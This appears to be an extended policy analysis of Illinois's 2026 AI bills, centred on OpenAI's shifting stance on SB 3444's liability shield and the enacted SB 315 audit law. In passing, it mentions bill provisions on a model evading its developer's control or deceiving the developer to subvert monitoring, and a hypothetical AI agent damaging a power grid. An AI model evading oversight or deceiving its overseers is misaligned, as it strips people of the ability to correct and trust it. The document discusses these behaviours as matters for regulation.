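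Competition makes this more important. According to a Lawfare essay, one company's irresponsible practices can weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful. For example, a developer that delays a model by a month to test it in a dozen languages may lose customers to a developer that doesn't. The risk of a large negligence judgment gives the second developer some reason to run the tests too.

It is less clear how much negligence law deters AI developers in practice. According to an essay in Noema, a developer that does the standard testing and safety training is unlikely to be liable if somebody tricks the model into helping with a massive scam. That is probably true even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains part of the problem: the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented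 the injury. Negligence law therefore gives a developer little reason to invent better safeguards than its competitors use.

SB 3444 might have taken more away from victims than it seems. A developer that had taken all the standard precautions would probably have won most of these cases without the bill's liability shield. The shield would have mattered most to developers whose precautions fell below normal practice, the ones negligence law gives a reason to improve.

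Careful developers would have gained something too, because defending a lawsuit is expensive even if the company wins. A single disaster could lead to suits in many states, and a company might settle weak claims to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. That is a decent argument for helping careful developers get weak cases dismissed more easily, but not much of one for protecting careless developers.

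### How low the fault standard was

Anat Lior criticized the bill's low bar by comparison with activities subject to strict liability. PPC Land gave oil spills and nuclear accidents as examples. Lior also told Munis that it would be very hard to prove that a company had intentionally done something involving AI. Hardly any company intends to cause a critical harm, so in practice nearly every victim of one would have had to prove recklessness.

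The comparison with nuclear accidents somewhat overstates how much the bill would have changed, because courts do not currently treat AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Without SB 3444, developers would realistically have faced a negligence standard. But the bill looks unusual by that standard too. Trucking companies and hospitals have to pay for injuries caused by ordinary carelessness however many people are hurt, whereas the bill could have shielded AI developers from liability when that number was very large.

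Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property attorney quoted by PPC Land, argued that by describing an AI model as a mere "component" of a system, the bill left no legal subject to hold responsible and reduced liability to "compliance rituals". The conclusion about liability is fair, but it follows from SB 3444 excusing the developer, which it identified clearly enough, rather than from its definition of a model. Gurevich also pointed out that the definition might cover components that are not AI. This was sloppy drafting, though the bill's threshold for computing power would have made it mostly harmless.

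### What developers gave in return

Weil told Munis that SB 3444 offered developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for "a very weak requirement."

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a federal bill that would also have limited developers' liability. According to PYMNTS, it did so only when licensed professionals use a developer's product, and it attached conditions. That restriction makes some sense. A doctor who uses an AI model has the training to notice a bad answer and owes the patient a duty of care, but no professional fills that role when someone asks a model how to make nerve gas.

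California's SB 813 would have had private bodies certify AI models and given the owners of certified models a broad shield against injury and property claims. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms?* objected that this would put a heavy burden on the certifiers, because the shield would remove the main incentive for companies to be careful. If a certifier missed a serious flaw, the victims would bear the losses. The same objection applies more strongly to SB 3444, which didn't require any outside body to certify a model's safety.

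Supporters of SB 3444 could have responded to Weil by making its requirements stricter. That probably would not have satisfied Weil, who told Munis that reducing liability was the opposite of what legislators should do, but it might have satisfied people who accept a liability shield in principle and want developers to earn it.

### The 90 percent poll

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Wired that his group had surveyed Illinois residents on whether AI companies should be "exempt from liability", and PPC Land reported that 90 percent opposed the idea. Wisor told senators at the April hearing that most Illinoisans also supported regulating AI, especially to protect minors, according to Cutinello. The Secure AI Project does not appear to have published the poll's exact question, sample size or dates. The group had a stake in the result because it was supporting a rival bill.

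Sampling error could not explain a result near 90 percent, since even a poll of only 400 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The wording is a bigger concern, because "exempt from liability" sounds like a complete exemption, but SB 3444 had conditions and covered only critical harms. A pollster working for the other side might have asked whether a company that published a safety plan should have to pay for a terrorist's crime, and many of the same people would probably have said no.

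Polling on California's SB 1047 in 2024 offers some evidence on how much an advocate's involvement affects poll results. AIPI's *Poll*, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favored a strong version of the bill, found that 65 percent of Californians supported it and 25 percent opposed it. The institute later ran another poll jointly with an economist who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* (2024) reported that this online survey of 1,018 likely voters, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, again found about 2.5 times as many supporters as opponents. Because the ratio changed very little when an opponent was involved, the results are a reason not to dismiss a poll just because an advocacy group paid for it, though they don't show that the Illinois question was fair.

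In a Gallup survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Public Citizen is an advocacy group and chose which polls to include. The survey question was about rules in general, not lawsuits.

The Illinois poll is good evidence that very few people like exempting AI companies from liability. That unpopularity would have made SB 3444 awkward for a senator to defend in a campaign. The poll is much weaker evidence of what people would think of an exemption with strict conditions, or of how many had any view on the subject before the poll.

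### Forecasts that the bill would fail

Wisor told Wired that the bill had a slim chance of passing. Experts who spoke to Munis agreed, partly because Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI. In 2008 the state passed one of the country's first major laws on biometric data. In 2019 it required employers to tell job applicants when they used AI in video interviews. It prohibited AI-based discrimination at work in 2024, according to Transformer's *AI’s next big blue battleground*, and banned AI therapy in 2025.

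Those laws concern privacy, discrimination and health care, so they are only rough evidence of how legislators would vote on catastrophic harm. A much better reason to expect the shield to fail is that Senator Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, said the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief for AI developers. In the same email, which Politico reported on 14 April, five days after the hearing, he said Illinois had a long history of holding corporations responsible for negligence and that this would not change for the AI industry.

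SB 3444 would have changed that for the largest disasters, so Cunningham was in effect disowning the main provision of his own bill. He may have filed OpenAI's proposal as a starting point for negotiations without meaning to pass it as written, which is common in statehouses. Or he may have changed his mind after seeing the press coverage.

By then, OpenAI also sounded more flexible. Although SB 3444 had no penalties for noncompliance similar to those in California and New York, a spokesperson told Politico that the company would work with Illinois on a consistent safety framework that included them.

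The forecasts were right. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on the bill after it went back to the Committee on Assignments in May. OpenAI had disavowed the shield earlier that month, so it is unknown whether senators would have rejected it if the company had still supported it.

### Anthropic's opposition

Anthropic announced its opposition to the bill in the week after the hearing and also lobbied Cunningham about it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told Munis that good transparency legislation should hold companies accountable and not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." That was an exaggeration, because victims could still have sued for smaller disasters and for recklessness. But a developer that was merely careless could have avoided liability for a critical harm.

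The company's position on liability had been fairly consistent. In 2024 it wanted California to hold developers responsible when a poor safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe, but it was less enthusiastic about rules that applied before any harm occurred.

In Illinois, Anthropic supported SB 3261, which had a good many such rules. Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented it at the same hearing as SB 3444. The text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, applied its main catastrophic-risk duties to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish and follow a plan that, if successfully implemented, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,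 or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident had to involve:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or certain serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

SB 3261 also prohibited these companies from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Governor Hochul had removed a similar ban from New York's RAISE Act a few months earlier. SB 3261's deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents and its rules on redactions were much like those in California's SB 53.

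In the concert hall attack, the developer tested its model only in English and followed its own plan. Under SB 3444, the victims could not have sued the developer for negligence. Under SB 3261, there would have been a dispute about whether the plan was good enough, since a plan that covers only English arguably wouldn't prevent unreasonable risk.

### Children and chatbots

The second half of SB 3261 dealt with children, whom SB 3444 did not mention. It covered chatbots that minors were likely to use, that had at least a million monthly users, and whose providers had at least $25 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. These providers would have had to publish a plan for assessing and reducing risks to children, as well as summaries of their safety assessments when they put a new model into a chatbot.

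Munis reported that SB 3261 would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The bill listed those harms in its definition of a "child safety risk", which determined what a company had to plan for and assess. That is different from having to compensate a family, so Munis's description seems to go further than the definition.

The reporting rule was narrower than the planning rule. If a chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old to self-harm and the child was injured, the company would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days. It would not have had to report severe distress without physical injury, although its plan should have addressed that risk.

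SB 3261 also defined a child safety risk by whether a human who behaved like the chatbot would have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This comparison helped determine what a company had to plan for. SB 3444 also compared a model's conduct with a human's, but its comparison could have determined whether victims could sue.

### What each company stood to gain

OpenAI had a commercial interest in SB 3444. The bill's liability shield would have removed most of the company's exposure to the largest negligence claims Illinois law allowed, in exchange for documents, most of which it already produced. That could have made OpenAI easier to insure and more attractive to investors.

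The bill's shield would not have protected AI companies from most of the lawsuits they faced in spring 2026. Wisor told senators that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. According to Transformer, the family of a school shooting victim was suing OpenAI in May, alleging that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to use firearms and when to attack to maximize casualties. A human carried out that attack with a gun, so on the most natural reading of the bill it would not have been a critical harm, however many people had died. OpenAI's interest in the shield therefore mainly concerned future disasters.

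Anthropic would probably have qualified for the same liability shield, which would have saved it money after a disaster. This makes its opposition to the bill more credible than if the shield had covered only OpenAI. However, Anthropic had little to lose by opposing the bill, since most observers expected it to fail, and it could present itself as more responsible than its closest rival.

SB 3261 would have suited Anthropic commercially as well. According to the bill's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks, so a company with a well-staffed safety team would have had little new to do, while a rival that had invested less would have had to catch up. The rules on children would probably have burdened OpenAI more, because ChatGPT has far more consumer users than Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. In May it was reportedly about to raise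 $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation, higher than OpenAI's, according to Transformer.

Neither company's position is much evidence about which bill was better. A company can support a good law for profit, and SB 3261 would have protected the public more than SB 3444 whatever Anthropic's motives were. SB 3261 later became SB 315, which both companies endorsed.

### Losses too large to insure

There is a better case for limiting AI developers' liability than the one OpenAI made in April, and part of it concerns insurance. Insurers estimate risks largely from past losses, and they have no record of catastrophes caused by frontier models. If they refuse to cover a $50 billion disaster, one attack could bankrupt a developer. That would leave most of the victims uncompensated and could shut down a service that many hospitals and businesses rely on.

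Congress dealt with a similar problem in the nuclear industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry has to pay after an accident. It also led to insurance pools, funded by the major nuclear companies, that pay out once a plant's own insurance runs out. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, these pools paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, PPC Land reported.

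But the nuclear system limits liability while making sure somebody pays the victims. Suppose an AI developer carried $500 million of insurance and six developers had each promised up to $300 million more after any disaster. If an AI agent then did $1.4 billion of damage to a power grid, the insurer would pay the first $500 million and the six companies would pay $150 million each. SB 3444 had no pool or insurance requirement, and would have left this loss with the grid operator and the factories unless they could recover it from someone other than the developer.

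Bullock told Politico that requiring AI companies to carry insurance would be "a decent step" because it would push insurers to assess the risks realistically. An insurer that had to pay for damage from a chemical attack would want to know how the developer had tested for that risk, and could charge a careless company more. The requirement would work poorly if no insurer offered enough cover, but the state could then require as much as the market would sell and leave the company responsible for the rest.

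Weil warned against copying the nuclear model in full. Weil told Politico that scientists broadly agree on how to prevent nuclear accidents, and the government regulates plants accordingly, but that there is no such agreement on AI. If the government covered the worst AI losses without similar regulation, it would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks."

The insurance argument is also a weak justification for SB 3444 because the shield started at $1 billion in damage. The $1.4 billion grid disaster would cost less than 5 percent of what Anthropic was reportedly about to raise. If the aim were to keep developers from going bankrupt, a cap on total damages at a much higher figure would do that while still making them pay for disasters they could afford.

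### Rules that companies can predict

In tort cases, courts can take years to decide what a company should have done. Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, asks readers to imagine a non-expert juror who already knows that a disaster happened and must decide whether an AI company chose reasonable tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was very young. By the time of the verdict, the technology will have changed so much that developers may learn almost nothing from it about what reasonable care now requires.

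This is probably the best argument for replacing some litigation with clear standards set in advance. Companies can budget for and follow standards they know, but if they have to guess, they may waste money on precautions that only look good in court. Fathom wants clearer standards of care rather than a broad exemption from liability, because it expects AI to become too widespread for such an exemption.

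SB 3444 provided little of that clarity. It set no minimum for testing or safeguards, so a developer could have complied fully and still not known what precautions a careful company takes. It would have made the outcome of many lawsuits more predictable, mainly because the victims would have lost.

Liability can also adapt without new legislation, because a duty of reasonable care becomes more demanding as better tests appear. If a legislature had instead written a list of required tests in 2023, much of it would probably have been out of date by 2026. This flexibility creates some uncertainty for developers, which a rebuttable presumption of care for companies that meet recognized standards would reduce.

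### Treating AI as a product

Illinois senators had already proposed a version of that presumption in two bills that would have made AI developers easier to sue. Senator Rachel Ventura filed SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), and Edly-Allen filed a nearly identical bill, SB 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). Both treated generative AI systems, among other systems, as products.

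| Bill | Main rule | What it would have meant for a victim |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Shield for developers after critical harms | Would have to prove recklessness or intent |
| SB 3261 | Safety plans, incident reports and a ban on unreasonable catastrophic risk | Could use a published plan as evidence |
| SB 3502 and SB 3590 | Product liability based on reasonable care | Would gain a claim alongside the common law |
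| SB 3368 | Chatbot companies may not disclaim liability for harmful information | Could sue despite a disclaimer |
| HB 5044 | Strict product liability for chatbots | Would not have to prove carelessness |

At the April hearing, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association objected to Ventura's bill. According to Cutinello, she said a product framework would be harmful because AI constantly evolves and responds to what people type. The objection has some merit. A toaster's design is fixed when it leaves the factory, while an AI company may change its model every few weeks, and the model's answer depends partly on the user. If somebody spends six hours manipulating a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer, it isn't obvious that the product was defective when it was sold.

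SB 3502 partly addressed this problem. A victim would have had to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical alternative design would have reduced the risk without making the product much less useful. The bill counted testing as part of a product's design. The victims of the concert hall attack could have argued that testing in Portuguese was a practical alternative, and the developer could have replied that nobody could have foreseen the gap.

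These requirements are close to ordinary negligence and to the "duty of care" that Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance preferred to strict liability. The industry's objection to product liability therefore applied more strongly to HB 5044, under which a chatbot provider could be liable even if it had been careful.

Abbate argued on First Amendment grounds that such liability would restrict the public's right to receive information. This concern was reasonable for parts of SB 3502, which defined harm to include damage to a person's reputation and some distortions of a person's behavior. A company worried about such claims might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians or religion. The argument is less convincing for physical disasters. A victim of a gas attack would allege that the developer failed to test its safeguards, rather than object to an opinion in the model's output, though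 the developer could answer that instructions are information too.

To qualify for the presumption in SB 3502, a company would have had to test and audit its system in line with industry best practice, reduce foreseeable risks as far as possible and disclose them. A court would then have presumed that its product was not defective unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have rewarded companies for being careful, whereas SB 3444 would have rewarded them mostly for publishing documents. But the clause referred to the "deployer", the business using or operating an AI system, so a developer that only supplied the model might not have qualified.

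That was one of several drafting problems. Read literally, SB 3502 required a victim to prove three failures, in the product's design, its warnings and its warranty, when the senators presumably meant any one to be enough. Another clause required the victim to prove that the developer had accounted for foreseeable uses of its system, which the developer would want to show. The trade association could have made a good case against the bill on these grounds alone.

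Both bills would also have applied to injuries that happened before they became law, as long as the victim sued afterwards. Companies could fairly object that they couldn't have known to take precautions that a later statute would require. The best answer is that the bills would mostly have required reasonable care, which the common law already required.

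## OpenAI's withdrawal and its support for SB 315

In mid-May, about five weeks after OpenAI testified for SB 3444, the company told the Illinois Senate that it did not want the bill's liability shield. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had represented OpenAI in April, wrote in testimony that Transformer obtained, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444."

According to the testimony, OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path toward harmonizing with emerging national standards. Niedermeyer wrote that the company had been "silent" on the liability shield and that "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework."

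The same week, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a stricter bill with no liability shield. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, told Moore that clear rules on safety, transparency, incident reporting and accountability were increasingly important. A spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that OpenAI would now do all it could to get SB 315 enacted.

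Niedermeyer clearly rejected the shield in SB 3444 but, in the quoted passages, didn't address whether OpenAI would accept one with stricter conditions. The statement was in the present tense, so it also doesn't show what the company wanted in February, when Senator Cunningham filed the bill.

### Whether the April support was an oversight

Chris Lehane, by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, later said that giving SB 3444 blanket support had been an oversight. This fits Niedermeyer's account if OpenAI meant to support only parts of the bill and forgot to exclude the rest. But a company can also deliberately stay silent about a provision because it wants the provision but would rather not defend it in public.

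The claim that OpenAI was silent on liability is fairly well supported, since none of the statements reporters quoted in April mentions it. Witness slips have no option for partial support, and OpenAI may have expected senators to rewrite the bill before any vote.

It is much harder to believe that nobody at OpenAI noticed the liability shield. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, the first sentence after the definitions begins "A developer shall not be held liable for critical harms". The official one-paragraph synopsis also puts the shield first, so even a lobbyist who had read only that would have found it.

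The bill's origin is also a problem for the explanation. According to Transformer, Cunningham, the sponsor, described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI". A company should know the main provision of a bill it initiated, even if it could easily miss a clause in one of the hundreds of bills written by others. Even if somebody else added the shield, OpenAI would already have known the idea from its federal request of March 2025.

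The oversight would also have had to continue after the hearing. When Wired asked about the bill in April, an OpenAI spokesperson praised its approach. Within days, Anthropic opposed the bill and Cunningham said that sweeping liability relief was highly unlikely to survive. If OpenAI had missed a clause, it could have said so that week, but there is no public sign of a correction until May.

It seems most plausible that OpenAI knew about the shield and misjudged how its support would look. That could fairly be called an oversight, though a different kind from failing to read the bill.

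Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed during the fight over SB 53, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that the company had consistently worked to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53. He said it had also watered down New York's law, largely by pressuring Governor Hochul. But he was pleasantly surprised by its position on SB 315, because he had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits, matching California's and New York's.

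Calvin called everything OpenAI had done before Illinois "extremely reactive and haphazard" and said that Illinois looked more like a "deliberate reset". The first remark gives Lehane's explanation some support, because a haphazard operation is more likely to endorse a bill without thinking it through. The second fits it less well, because a company correcting an oversight is pursuing what it wanted all along, not changing its approach. If there was a reset, it also came after the April hearing, since OpenAI's work in Illinois that year included supporting SB 3444.

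Transformer offered two possible explanations, a charitable one that OpenAI had come to appreciate the stakes and a less flattering one that Lehane was responding to the political mood. Some of OpenAI's other statements that week suggest that its views had changed on more than one clause. The company distanced itself from Leading the Future, the political group that Greg Brockman helped fund. It also supported an international body for AI governance and called on CAISI, the federal testing center, to develop auditing standards.

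OpenAI gave up very little by disavowing the shield, because the bill's sponsor had already all but ruled it out. Its endorsement of outside audits is better evidence of a change, because it could have supported SB 315 while asking senators to remove the audits, the way New York legislators had removed them in 2025 after the industry opposed them. Transformer believed it was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill.

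### Where SB 315 came from

SB 315 began as a placeholder, a bill that legislators file so that they have something to amend later. The version the Senate received in January 2025 made only technical changes to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill cleared a committee and its second reading in the Senate in 2025. Senator Mary Edly-Allen could therefore file an amendment with the AI provisions on 11 May 2026 and get a final Senate vote ten days later.

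Accounts differ on where those provisions came from. Transformer describes SB 315 as the Anthropic-supported bill that Edly-Allen had introduced in February as SB 3261. Moore reports that Edly-Allen gave up an earlier bill to support SB 315, which the main stakeholders had negotiated.

The enacted text resembles two of her February bills. SB 3312 had the same title, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and also sent incident reports to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). Its official synopsis does not mention audits. SB 3261 included audits of large frontier developers, and the Attorney General ran its reporting system, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). The law has features of both bills, so it is more than a renamed SB 3261. It requires developers to report incidents to both offices,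 and its audits more likely come from SB 3261.

Much of SB 3261 was dropped, including the half about children and chatbots. Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705 had similar rules. Moore reported that Anthropic supported that stricter bill.

The law also lacks SB 3261's ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk. A developer's plan only has to describe how the developer approaches such a risk, and doesn't have to be good enough to prevent it. Legislators also dropped SB 3312's proposal for ILCompute, a public cloud computing service.

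Edly-Allen told Moore that she had changed bills because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. Moore did not report whose red lines they were. OpenAI had more reason than Anthropic to resist the rules on children, but that is not evidence that OpenAI resisted them.

Senators changed the bill again between 19 and 21 May. The amendments specified who could perform an audit and what it had to include, and moved some deadlines from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the changes reflected requests from the emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. Schweikert does not list OpenAI, though its lobbyists may have been involved earlier.

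### Who is covered, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. SB 3444 had no revenue threshold because it offered developers protection, which small developers would have wanted as much as large ones.

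| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
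| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later |

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines much as SB 3261 did, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

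SB 315 requires a large developer's framework to cover most of the topics on SB 3444's list. Under SB 3444, a developer could have ignored those topics if it did not want the shield. The framework must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

The developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it may change that framework. For example, a company that had promised to have outside chemists test every model could delete the promise if the chemists were slow, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore release a model under the weaker framework before the public knew about the change. That is still better for the public than SB 3444's European route, under which the company could have kept its protocol private and broken it without losing the shield.

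Unlike SB 3444, the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for those made reasonably and in good faith.

### What developers must report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

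The port agent's $1.4 billion attack on the power grid would almost certainly count, as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If the attack had also cut power to a hospital and put patients in immediate danger, the 24-hour rule would apply.

Developers have to report some incidents even if nobody gets hurt. These include a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause on thefts of model weights applies only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most capable model and nobody was harmed, the company would not have to report the theft to Illinois under that clause.

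Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so a report published at release would come too late to reveal a problem during that period. The public won't see these summaries because the law exempts them, along with incident reports, from freedom-of-information requests.

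### What an auditor checks

Illinois was the first state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. The auditors check compliance with Section 10 of the law, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations in general. But the audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

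In practice, the auditor's main job will be to compare what a developer promised in its own framework with what it did. If the company promised that outside chemists would test a model and then skipped the test, the auditor should find out, because the law gives auditors access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. In its report, the auditor must describe and explain any material deviation and recommend how the company can comply better. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

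In the concert hall attack example, the developer tested its model for chemical weapons help only in English. If its framework promised tests in English and it ran them, an auditor could find that it had complied. The law does not require the auditor to test the model, decide whether it is safe to release or judge whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible.

The law might cover multilingual testing through its requirement that the framework describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If testing in a dozen languages had become standard, an auditor could ask why the framework omitted it. But the company might satisfy the law with even a poor explanation of its approach.

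Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law doesn't stop it from hiring a more agreeable one the next year. It can also make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking to protect trade secrets and national security. These precautions are reasonable for a firm whose model weights are worth billions, but they could make it harder for an auditor to document a disputed finding.

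Finding good auditors may be difficult at first. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence. The law requires "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts but not for frontier safety frameworks.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy. The version of RAISE first introduced in New York would have let the Attorney General request the full report. In Illinois, the developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

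The audits still have some use despite these limits, because a state without them has to rely mostly on whistleblowers. But an audit is only as strict as the developer's framework, and a developer that fears bad findings has a reason to promise less in it.

### Penalties

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer can incur these penalties by breaking its own framework, making a prohibited statement, or failing to publish a required document, report a critical safety incident or have an audit. A bad audit result is not in itself a violation, but the Attorney General could use it to decide what to investigate.

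The main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents within 72 hours, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. The emergency management agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement. The money matters little to companies of this size, so most of the deterrence will have to come from publicity, the risk of larger private lawsuits and the wish to avoid a public fight with the state.

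### Lawsuits by victims

The law contains no liability shield, and its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", according to Section 30. The commuter injured in the station attack and all 250 victims of the concert hall attack can still sue the developer for negligence.

However, another clause rules out a private right of action, so victims can't sue simply because a developer violated the act. Schweikert summarized one of the May amendments as clarifying that the bill creates no civil liability. That is a little too broad, because the act does create civil penalties, which only the Attorney General can pursue, and it preserves whatever liability a developer already had.

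A victim may still benefit from better evidence, such as an audit report showing that the developer skipped a promised test. The rule on keeping unredacted reports would help, since lawsuits often begin years after the event.

A developer could use the reports too. The company that tested only in English could show the jury a clean audit and argue that it had been careful. The victims would reply that the auditor had checked whether the company followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate, and the jury would decide. Under SB 3444, a court would have dismissed the victims' negligence claim if the company had met the conditions for the shield.

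### Harmonization without a shield

SB 315 weakens the reason Niedermeyer gave for supporting SB 3444, which was that OpenAI wanted a path to harmonization with national standards. SB 315 provides such a path without protecting anyone from lawsuits.

The emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the Illinois rules. The substitute must have incident-reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require independent audits. A developer that declares it will follow the substitute is deemed to comply with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates Illinois law if it falls short.

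This goes further than the deemed-compliance clauses in California and New York, which cover only incident reports. It is also much stricter than SB 3444, under which a developer could have qualified by signing a testing agreement. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. A voluntary review would not meet the Illinois conditions unless the federal government added audits and incident reporting.

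OpenAI could have asked for something like this in April, or supported SB 3312. Harmonization explains why OpenAI wanted Illinois to pass a frontier safety bill, but not why it chose the one with a liability shield.

### The trade groups' objections

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, but some of the industry opposed the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and smaller AI companies, called them an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, Schweikert reported. This was a weak objection to the bill's immediate effect, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to hire an auditor.

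Kudon had two better points. One was that $500 million might not be much money for an AI company in a few years, and the law does not raise the threshold automatically. The other was that a small firm that adapts somebody else's open model might count as a frontier developer. The definition adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so a firm that did only the fine-tuning could plausibly be covered. Such a firm would not need an audit, but it would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

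He also complained, correctly, that Illinois was departing from a plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation. OpenAI told senators that it wanted a consistent national standard, yet it supported a bill that required more than California or New York did. In May 2026 the audits set Illinois apart from every other state, though one could see them as a new standard for others to copy.

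TechNet, the trade group that had warned in April about Illinois becoming an outlier, objected to the audits themselves. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said Illinois would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Senate Republican leader John Curran had made a similar point on 13 May, saying he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor.

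The amendments addressed Curran's objection better than Linero's. Auditors must now have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. But no state body certifies auditors, and two competent firms could still disagree about whether a company had "substantially complied" with a vague framework.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the bill a positive development but a low baseline. He worried that such modest standards could become the long-term norm rather than a first step. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project was more enthusiastic. He told Transformer that it was "very good" for two frontier companies to endorse third-party audits.

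### The votes, and the end of SB 3444

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Didech, whose own bill had the rules on children, was the chief House sponsor of SB 315. Curran, the Republican who had questioned the audits, and Tony McCombie, the House Republican leader, co-sponsored it.

SB 3444 went back to the Committee on Assignments on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. SB 3312 went back the same day under the same rule, so the Senate did not single out SB 3444. By then Cunningham was publicly supporting the Senate's package of AI bills instead. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, he said that Illinois could not afford "to wait for Washington to act". LegiScan lists him among those who added their names to SB 315 in the last week of May.

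Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. Latham & Watkins dates the signing to the 7th, but *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported it on the evening of the 6th. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said before signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, and he blamed special interests for their failure to do so.

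## OpenAI's state-by-state campaign after Illinois

For OpenAI, SB 315 was part of a multistate plan. Chris Lehane described the plan to Politico in May, the day before the Illinois Senate passed the bill, and called it "reverse federalism". Large states would copy one another's frontier safety laws until those laws worked as a national standard. In June, OpenAI published the other half of the plan, in which Congress would adopt the states' rules and then stop states from regulating the same risks.

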